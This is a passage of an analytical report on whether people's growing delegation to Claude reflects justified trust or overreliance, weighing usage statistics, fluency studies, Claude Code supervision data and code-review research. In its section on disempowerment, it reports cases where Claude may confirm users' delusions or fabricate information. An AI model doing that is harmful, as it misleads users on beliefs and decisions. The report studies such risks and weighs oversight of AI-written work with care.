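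METR, an organisation that tests AI models' ability to work on their own, provides an outside measure in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, Appel and colleagues cite a METR figure of 2 hours. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which still leaves a large improvement. The two release dates span most of the period covered by Anthropic's samples, and the tasks in METR's benchmark are the same for everyone who tries it, whereas Claude's users choose their own.

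Claude's models therefore did improve while directive use was rising, at least at software. That improvement is necessary for the calibrated reading, but it is also consistent with overreliance. A model that can now do a two-hour task half the time probably makes fewer mistakes on ten-minute tasks, but users can still check far less than that improvement justifies. They also can't infer much from METR's figure about the error rate for a translation or a summary, which they need to know when deciding whether to read one.

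### The fall in November

The directive share fell by seven points after Sonnet 4.5 came out. If better models were all that mattered, it should have kept rising. Habit alone explains the fall no better, because people used to handing over whole tasks without checking back would have had to lose the habit within three months, and in most occupations at once.

The figures for feedback loops, the other kind of automated conversation, make the difficulty clearer. Subtracting the directive share from automation gives their share.

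| Sample | Directive | Feedback loop | Feedback loops as a share of automated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 20% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 29% |

The share of automated conversations in which users came back with feedback fell from about a third in the first sample to a fifth in August, then rose to more than a quarter by November. Rounding makes the last column uncertain by a few points, but not enough to obscure this pattern.

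In the invented example about scripts, people came back only when they had tested a script and found it faulty, so the share who came back was the share who tested multiplied by the share of faulty scripts. If real automated conversations worked the same way, neither a change in Claude's error rate nor a change in testing is believable as the whole explanation for the shifts in how many users came back. If users always tested equally often, the error rate must have fallen by about 40% up to August and then risen by about 40% by November, just after a stronger model had arrived. If the error rate stayed the same, users must have tested about 40% less often in August than at the start, then returned most of the way to their original rate by November for no obvious reason.

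Both readings can be adjusted to fit the usage records. People may give a better model harder work, so that it fails about as often as before, which would fit calibrated trust well. Appel and colleagues mention this possibility when they warn that a more capable model may not show a higher success rate in their data. But Anthropic only began estimating task complexity with the November sample, so there is no August figure for comparison. Overreliance would fit if people delegated too freely over the summer, suffered for it and became more careful. The records neither support nor contradict that.

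Anthropic's explanation is that the features it added that autumn encouraged collaboration. This fits the main change in November, when people iterated more on their work. But file creation could also let someone get a finished spreadsheet from one request, and memory might shorten conversations by saving people from explaining themselves again. If new features encouraged delegation in spring and collaboration in autumn, they can be used to explain a shift in either direction.

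The sample changed too. Appel and colleagues report that the August data came from the Free and Pro plans, while the November data also included Max, a more expensive plan with higher usage limits. If Max subscribers iterate as much as long-standing users do, including them would lower the directive share, though the paper doesn't include their number.

Two other changes probably explain less of the decline. Educational tasks rose from about 12% of conversations in August to 15% in November, when many students were back in class. But if students had caused the decline, conversations in which people ask for explanations should have grown most, and they did not. Programmers were also moving work from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, which Claude Code and other software use to reach the model. However, computer and mathematical tasks shrank only from about 36% of Claude.ai conversations to 34%,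 too little to explain a decline across many occupations.

In the next sample, from February 2026, augmentation rose slightly, to 53% according to PPC Land, and automation did not rebound. Anthropic reports that a growing number of sign-ups had brought in more casual users, and personal use on Claude.ai rose from 35% of conversations to 42%. If newcomers with simple requests were the main cause of directive use, automation should have risen again.

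### ChatGPT over the same period

If people were coming to trust AI more in general, delegation should have risen on other chatbots too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans into "asking", where the user wants information or advice, "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something such as an email or code, and "expressing", which is neither. About 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking grew faster than doing over the year up to mid-2025.

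On Claude.ai, directive use was growing during much of that time, partly replacing conversations in which people wanted to learn something. The two services appear to have moved in opposite directions, which counts against any explanation that applies to all chatbot users, whether justified confidence or spreading carelessness.

The ChatGPT study is only weak evidence about directive use, because its "doing" category measures something different. If someone revises an essay with ChatGPT over twenty messages, most of those messages count as "doing", but Anthropic would classify the conversation as task iteration. Someone who asks for a single fact has delegated the search for it, yet that message counts as "asking". The ChatGPT study also counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations, so long exchanges have more weight in the ChatGPT figures. In addition, people were increasingly using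 ChatGPT outside work, where they often want advice, and this growth could have hidden a rise in delegation at work.

### Experienced users

Long-standing users are less directive than newer ones, which counts against the idea that practice makes people careless. They also get better results. Anthropic found that conversations from accounts at least six months old were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as Claude judged it.

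Experienced users' advantage might come from bringing tasks that Claude is good at. To test this, Anthropic compared old and new accounts within the same narrow task, for example among people who all wanted a financial analysis of a specific company. The advantage shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the user's country, it was about 4 points. So differences in task explain some of the advantage, but most of it remains.

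This is hard to attribute to experience because early users were self-selected and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Many early users may be technically skilled people who would have got good results on their first day. If Claude failed mostly for people who delegated badly, those people would be more likely to leave, and the remaining long-standing users would look skilled and cautious even if none of them had changed. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and its controls for differences between tasks can't correct for differences between users.

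The controls also apply only to success, so the gap in directive use is an unadjusted difference between averages. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in what the two groups use Claude for. Users with older accounts are 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work, and their prompts take more education to understand. A scientist revising a manuscript has more reason to go back and forth than someone checking a football score, whatever either of them thinks of Claude.

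Less directive use also does not show that experienced users check the AI's work enough. A user can ask for ten rounds of changes to a report without checking any of its figures.

### High-adoption countries

Countries differ in a similar way. Appel and colleagues measure adoption by dividing a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with a score of 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In August 2025, Israel had the highest score, at 7, while the United States had 3.62 and India had 0.27. People in countries with higher scores automate less.

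Task mix could explain this, since over half of the use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues therefore calculated the automation share each country would have if its people automated each kind of task as often as people do worldwide. They then compared the variation in automation and adoption that this expected share did not predict. After this adjustment, countries with an adoption score 1 point higher had an automation share about 3 percentage points lower. Adoption accounted for about 39% of the remaining variation in automation between countries.

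This could mean that societies learn to collaborate with AI as they use it more. But countries with high adoption also tend to be richer, and more of their users can pay for a subscription. People on a free plan with a tight message limit have good reason to put everything into one request. Appel and colleagues suggest that cultural and economic factors may play a part, or that early adopters in each country use AI in more automated ways. The early-adopter explanation fits poorly with the later finding that long-standing users are less directive, although early adopters in one country may differ from those in another.

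In November, Appel and colleagues found the same pattern between countries but no significant relationship between US states, where incomes and uses vary less. They also found no sign that low-adoption countries were catching up between August and November, so a change in the mix of countries is unlikely to explain the fall in directive use. Whether such a change explains the rise remains open, because Anthropic published no breakdown by country before August.

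### Success rates as Claude judges them

Whether people delegate too much depends on how often delegated work is wrong. The closest thing to an error rate in the Index is the success rate, which Anthropic introduced with the November 2025 sample. Appel and colleagues asked Claude whether each conversation had completed its task, and it judged that 67% of conversations on Claude.ai had. The rate was 78% for help with managing everyday life and 61% for software development. The overall rate on the API was 49%.

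Longer tasks fail more often. On the API, success dropped from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that users in a chat break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. The API data consist of single requests and responses, so they don't include such corrections. People also avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail at, which makes the success rates higher than they would be for all the tasks people might have given it.

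Many of the failures counted in the 33% rate must have been obvious. If Claude refuses a request or produces a program that won't start, the user knows without checking, so the rate overstates how often a check would help. If no failure were noticeable without a check, the 3-minute check from the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors, would save time on average whenever an uncaught error wasted more than about 11 minutes.

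The success rate also counts some faulty outputs as successes. Claude judges success by reading the conversation. If a summary contains a wrong date and the user says thanks and leaves, the judge will miss the mistake unless it recognises that the date is wrong. A model from the same family probably wrote the summary, so the judge may share the false belief that led to the mistake.

A success rate based on Claude's judgments doesn't show how many of the counted successes contain errors. Suppose that 67 out of 100 outputs are good and Claude judges all 100 correctly. The success rate is 67%, with no hidden errors. Now suppose that only 60 are good, and Claude passes 57 of those along with 10 of the 40 faulty ones. The success rate is again 67%, but 10 of the conversations counted as successes contain a fault that Claude missed, and some of those users will have missed it too.

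Appel and colleagues tested the measure by comparing Claude's judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. They consider it accurate about direction but not exact, which makes it reasonable for comparing long tasks with short ones. But the researcher, like Claude, was reading transcripts and could not see what happened to the work afterwards.

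The measure also came too late to cover the rise. Without a success rate for August or the first sample, nobody can say whether Claude failed less often on Claude.ai as people delegated more. The judge is likely to be least reliable on directive conversations, where Claude may have only the request and its own answer to go on. In a feedback loop, by contrast, the user's next message often reveals whether the output worked.

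## Checking that can be seen inside conversations

Some checks are visible in the chat, such as when a user asks Claude where a figure came from, objects to a step in its argument or points out something it overlooked. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) counts such acts in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from 20 to 26 January 2026. It uses a framework that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with Anthropic to describe safe and effective work with AI. Of the framework's 24 behaviours, 11 are observable in a chat, and Claude marked each as present or absent in every conversation.

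Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and noticed that it might lack context in 20.3%. They gave instructions much more often, clarifying their goal in 51.1% of conversations and giving examples of what they wanted in 41.1%. The most common behaviour, at 85.7%, was iteration, which means building on Claude's earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on.

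Many conversations contain no factual claim, or none that would do harm if wrong, so the 8.7% doesn't mean that users were careless in the other 91.3%. The figure for questioning depends on Claude as well as the user, because Anthropic defines the behaviour as questioning reasoning that doesn't hold up. If Claude reasoned better, that figure would fall even if users read its answers as critically as before.

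### Iteration and questioning

Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations with iteration and 3.2% of those without, or 5.6 times as often. They spotted missing context four times as often when there was iteration (22.8%) as when there wasn't (5.7%). Anthropic advises people to treat Claude's first reply as a starting point and push back on anything that seems wrong.

The link between iterating and challenging answers is partly a matter of definition, because challenging an answer instead of accepting it and moving on helps make a conversation iterative. Longer conversations also give users more chances to object, and one objection is enough for the whole conversation to count as including a challenge. Anthropic acknowledges that something else, such as a complex task, could cause both behaviours. The ratios therefore don't show that people would catch more errors if they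 iterated more.

They also provide little evidence about directive use, because the sample includes only conversations with several rounds. Someone who asks for a translation, gets it and leaves is not in the data. Even in the 1,406 conversations without iteration, the user wrote again, perhaps to start on something else.

A single week cannot show whether checking is rising or falling. This was Anthropic's first such count, and there is no matching one for August 2025, when the directive share was 39%. Within the week, most rates varied by only one to five percentage points from day to day, so the figures do not reflect one odd day. Most rates were also similar across six languages.

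### Finished-looking output

Claude produced an artifact, such as an app, code or a document, in 12.3% of the conversations. Users gave more guidance in these conversations but did less visible checking.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specifies the format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Gives examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
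| Iterates | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Spots missing context | 15.8% | 21% | −5.2 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questions the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% | −3.1 |

The differences are as Anthropic reported them and don't always exactly match the rounded percentages. Fact-checking had the largest relative drop, at about 40%.

If overreliance is the explanation, people treat work as finished because it looks finished. A report with headings and a table looks careful whether or not its figures are right. Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, so a drop in scrutiny is more worrying if artifacts tend to involve such tasks.

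The drop is more striking because artifact conversations had more iteration, which generally comes with more questioning. Based on the rates in the data, questioning would have been about 1.4 points higher with an artifact than without if it had depended only on whether users iterated. Instead, it was 3.1 points lower. When people refined an artifact, they apparently asked for changes more often than they asked whether it was right.

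Anthropic offers two other explanations. Artifacts may involve tasks in which facts matter less than whether the result looks good and works, such as designing a user interface. Or people may check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Both would be consistent with calibrated trust. Running code is often quicker and more reliable than asking Claude to explain its reasoning, so a sensible user might never ask.

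The table suggests another explanation for why users identified missing context less often. Users who had clarified their goal, specified a format and given examples had already supplied much of what Claude needed, so less was missing. This doesn't explain the drop in fact-checking, since a clear brief doesn't make Claude's facts correct.

Anthropic's figures combine code with documents, but code is much easier to check outside the conversation. If users also checked facts less often in reports and legal drafts, the case for overreliance would be much stronger. The artifact finding gives reason to suspect that polished output discourages checking, but it compares different tasks at one point in time. A shift towards artifacts also could not explain much of a change in overall checking. Even if their share of conversations doubled, the 3.7-point gap would lower the overall rate of fact-checking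 by less than half a point.

### Failures that users pass over

Counting users' objections misses the errors nobody objected to. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for such errors in WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their transcripts. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user worked with the AI, and a group of language models looked for failures. A failure was visible if the user gave some sign of it in the chat and invisible if the conversation only appeared to go well.

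The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent, but they reacted to more of them. Every failure was invisible in 22% of the most fluent users' conversations that had failures, compared with 86% for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof conclude that people should engage actively with AI instead of accepting what it produces.

However, fluent users passed over a failure in about 26% of all their conversations, counting those that contained both kinds of failure, compared with about 21% for the least fluent group. Fluent users also took on much harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5. They were probably better at noticing failures on tasks of equal difficulty, but despite their habit of pushing back, they did not have fewer unnoticed failures per conversation.

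The two ratings also overlap. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low fluency, so people who didn't object were likely to be rated low, and their failures were likely to be invisible for the same reason. The fluency rating also describes only one conversation, so an expert who asked for a quick translation and left would probably look like a novice.

The WildChat sample covers more than two years, unlike the Fluency Index. The proportion of conversations in the least fluent group rose over that time, most sharply from April 2025. Much of the sharp rise came from what Potts and Sudhof think was an online agent run through the free service. Without the agent's transcripts, the rise is smaller and noisier. It could reflect growing overreliance, but also an influx of people with simple requests. The anonymous users of a free research service may also differ a good deal from Claude's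 customers.

### Handing over judgments and beliefs

People also let AI systems decide what they should believe, who is in the right and what to do about their private lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes.

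Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that had almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings in a test were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard with only four levels. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

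| Type of potential | What a severe case involves | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions across areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 6,000 |

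Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those on software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Sharma and colleagues found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

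Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but remained below 10%. Conversations on the riskiest topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

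The rise may still come from a change in who gives feedback, and why. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 40 are complaints about basic failures. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, 80 conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.25%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that users may have become more comfortable discussing their vulnerabilities. They don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

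Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, for tasks as well as beliefs.

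People come closest to handing over a task when they ask Claude to write a personal message and then send it unchanged. Some came back to say that they regretted it or that the message did not sound like them. They had used an output without finding its fault, as someone might use a contract they hadn't read. But they may have read the message carefully and only understood what was wrong when they saw the reply.

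For most directive use, the resemblance is weaker. A user can run a script or have a translation checked, but has no comparable test for whether to leave a partner. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone isn't necessarily harmful, and they screened out much of the technical work that makes up a large part of Claude's use. They report an increase throughout a period that ended in late 2025, whereas the directive share had already fallen by November. Their results are some evidence that people were deferring more to Claude on personal matters, but not that programmers were checking less code.

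Many of the conversations they describe were also very long. In one group, people asked Claude for one romantic message after another, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and used its wording with little or no change. A classifier that looks for minimal back-and-forth would be unlikely to label those conversations directive. So a shift from directive use to longer conversations, like the one in November, doesn't show that users became more careful.

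### The limits of conversation text

A transcript is good evidence of checking when the user reports what a check found. It can also be good evidence of an uncaught error when the user builds on a false claim in later messages. Potts and Sudhof call the acceptance of a confidently stated error a "confidence trap". Researchers can identify one if they or the labelling model can recognise the claim as false.

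Silence is much harder to interpret. Potts and Sudhof call it "the walkaway" when a user leaves without complaining and with the goal unresolved. They consider it the hardest type of failure to identify, because the only sign is that the user stops writing. The user may have given up, found the answer elsewhere or failed to notice that anything was wrong. When Claude's answer looks complete, there is no reason even to suspect a failure.

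Changes in visible checking can also mislead. Suppose 10% of users ask Claude for a source and then read it. If a new version of Claude includes links in its answers, some of those users will click a link instead of asking, and others who never checked before may click too. Visible checking would fall while actual checking rose. A user can also appear to check by asking "are you sure?" and then accept whatever Claude replies, which may not reveal an error.

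Classifiers also introduce errors. In a pilot that gave outside researchers access to Claude usage data, Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could lead the classifier to put conversations in misleading categories. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat failed on Claude conversations, and these mistakes are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the underlying conversations. Researchers can reread WildChat transcripts, but those contain more casual and creative use than Claude conversations do.

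One study from that pilot, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), covers about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. Humans led the work in 72% of them, and according to Anthropic, people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. This is some evidence that people don't accept the output wholesale, although they can adapt a text without checking it. The study also classed 56% of the conversations it could assess as consequential or more serious, which suggests that people don't bring Claude only trivial work that they could safely leave unchecked. It doesn't establish whether they checked the consequential work more carefully, as people with calibrated trust would.

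## How people supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes a programming task or needs help. The software logs each action the programmer approves, each time the programmer stops the agent halfway, and often the test results. The project's history later shows whether a colleague reviewed the new code and whether anyone had to remove it. These records let researchers see some of the checking that is missing from chat transcripts. But code is easier to test than most work, so even careful supervision of coding agents would not show that people read AI-drafted contracts with the same care.

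### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks permission for every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but users can also approve everything in advance. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used this full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced people.

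Anthropic interprets the doubling of auto-approval as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the increase is not a sign of overreliance, because experienced users still supervise the agent.

The shift to auto-approval alone is unlikely to explain why experienced users interrupt more often. That explanation assumes that people interrupt at a fixed rate under each method, and that experience changes only how often they choose auto-approval over approving each action. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns while auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would then have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. A gap that wide is implausible. Experienced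 users probably interrupt more under both methods, perhaps because they bring harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges.

Longer turns can mean less supervision of each action, even when a user interrupts a larger share of turns. If a user's turns grow from 5 actions to 12 while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, interruptions per 100 actions fall from 1 to 0.75.

The figures also compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the figures in February averaged about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start. Others may have changed a default setting because it annoyed them. On Claude.ai, long-standing users delegate whole tasks less than newcomers do, so experience does not always make people less involved.

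People who stop approving each step may not be giving up much checking. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. They may be reading carefully and finding most actions harmless, or they may be clicking without reading. The programmer Simon Willison thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps tires them without making them safe. Anthropic has since added an auto mode, in which a classifier checks for destructive actions before they run. Users who switch to it replace their own approval with an automated check, so later figures on auto-approval may not be comparable with earlier ones.

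### Whether people interrupt at the right moments

A high interruption rate is useful only if people stop the agent when it is going wrong. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, and two users each interrupt 9 turns, a rate of 9%. One stops 8 faulty turns and 1 good one. The other interrupts at random and on average stops only about 1 faulty turn.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* goes beyond the data in reporting that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. Anthropic does not report what share of the agent's mistakes led to an interruption, or how many interruptions stopped work that was going well.

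It does report the reasons for interrupting, as Claude classified them in a sample of 500,000 cases. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the result, and in another 7% they already had enough help. So perhaps a third of interruptions involve something like catching an error, and in some of those the user is only adding information they forgot to give.

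Users interrupted more on complex tasks, where errors are more likely, as people with calibrated trust would. But complex tasks may also have longer turns, which leave more time to interrupt. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help only with problems the model detects, not with errors it makes confidently.

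Anthropic found a less reassuring pattern among customers who build their own agents on its API. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains the difference, but it also means people supervise individual steps least on the tasks where the most can go wrong. The stakes may often be low enough to excuse this, since only 0.8% of actions on the API appeared irreversible, but users still have to notice a mistake before they can undo it.

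The evidence most favourable to calibrated trust comes from Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less is a sensible response to an agent that fails less often.

However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over all sessions. Claude also judged whether the tasks succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't give the starting success rate. A doubling from 20% to 40% would reduce failures by a quarter, and a doubling from 40% to 80% would reduce them by two-thirds. Interventions fell by 39%, which is more than failures would fall in the first case and less than in the second.

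Anthropic suspects that most users intervene more than they need to. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours, but a model that fails the other half still needs supervision.

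### Expertise and who makes the decisions

People can also guide an agent by making good decisions before it starts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A user who decides what counts as finished has at least set a standard to check the result against.

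Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-level scale. A typical novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of the difference comes from what people were working on. Once Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each additional level of expertise added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Across the whole scale, that is about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

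People who handed over more at once also got better results.

| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

The results better fit calibrated trust, where people delegate more when they know enough to direct the agent and to recover when it fails. If delegation were mainly a sign of carelessness, we would expect the opposite.

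The rating is partly circular, though, because Claude judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Part of the finding is therefore that people who visibly check and correct the agent succeed more often, which doesn't show that they succeeded because they knew the field.

"Verified" success can also include work that nobody checked. A session qualifies if Claude judges that it succeeded and there is at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a change saved to the project's record), or the user's explicit approval. A user who commits faulty code without reading it can therefore produce a verified success, so the measure is better at identifying work that people accepted than work that was right.

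The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. As with debugging on Claude.ai, this could mean that the code had fewer faults or that people noticed fewer of them.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before it merges into the main code. Researchers can use these requests to study how work is checked by someone other than the person who delegated it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

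By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same calendar months and attribute part of this increase, a 1.46-fold rise, to adopting AI tools and continuing to use them. Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code.

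| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People at the company reviewed more code than before, but far more code also went without human review. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. By a rough calculation from the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

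Reviewers who approve a pull request without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at it. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers were still reading everything as carefully as before, the share of pull requests that needed a comment must have halved just as their workload doubled. That could have happened if AI improved the code, but the simpler explanation is that reviewers were short of time.

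People reviewed both AI-written and other code less often, but gave AI code slightly more attention when they did review it. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. A general decline in review looks more like overreliance than a response to better AI. But by the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so there were few others to compare them with.

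The best defence of the company's approach is its automated review. If the AI reviewer catches most faults, human review adds less and people can reasonably do less of it. He and colleagues did not measure how many faults the AI reviewer caught. They also did not report whether the changes that skipped human review were the safe ones, so it is unclear whether skipping it was a sensible use of reviewers' time or neglect.

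Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so the light review of their work partly predates agents.

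In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Fast merging is therefore weak evidence of careless review, especially since the agents may have had smaller tasks. The findings on open-source projects in *On Autopilot?* (2026) are more worrying. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true for code written without AI. Calibrated reviewers would normally look harder at work from people who don't know the code, unless those people had taken on only simple tasks.

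### What a flat revert rate shows

Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, but all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share that were reverts fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier generally rather than repairing AI-authored changes unusually often.

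This is good evidence that less human review did not cause a sudden collapse in quality. If it had let through many changes that broke the product within days, developers would have had to revert changes more often.

Reverts reveal only the faults that people notice and choose to fix by reverting. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, people notice half of the faults, and they revert half of those they notice. They then revert 1% of changes, and another 2% contain unnoticed faults. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 1% of changes, while the share with unnoticed faults triples to 6%. This could easily happen when fewer people read the code, because less review lets in more faults and leaves fewer people who know the code well enough to spot them later.

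Some faults rarely lead to a revert. A security hole may go undetected until someone exploits it, and a wrong formula can produce believable figures for years. Code that duplicates existing functions works today but makes later changes harder. When other work already depends on a faulty change, developers usually repair it with a new one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker and could not tell whether the faults were old or new. Their data end in April 2026, when much of the AI-written code was only a few months old.

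The merge rate adds little evidence. He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. It also depends on the same reviewers whose standards are in question. If they became more lenient, more faulty code would be merged without lowering the rate.

### When there is too much to read

An agent can produce text much faster than anyone can read it. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, each prompt led to an average of 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, reading that takes ten minutes, and a typical session has about four prompts. People who run several sessions at once soon run out of time to read all the output.

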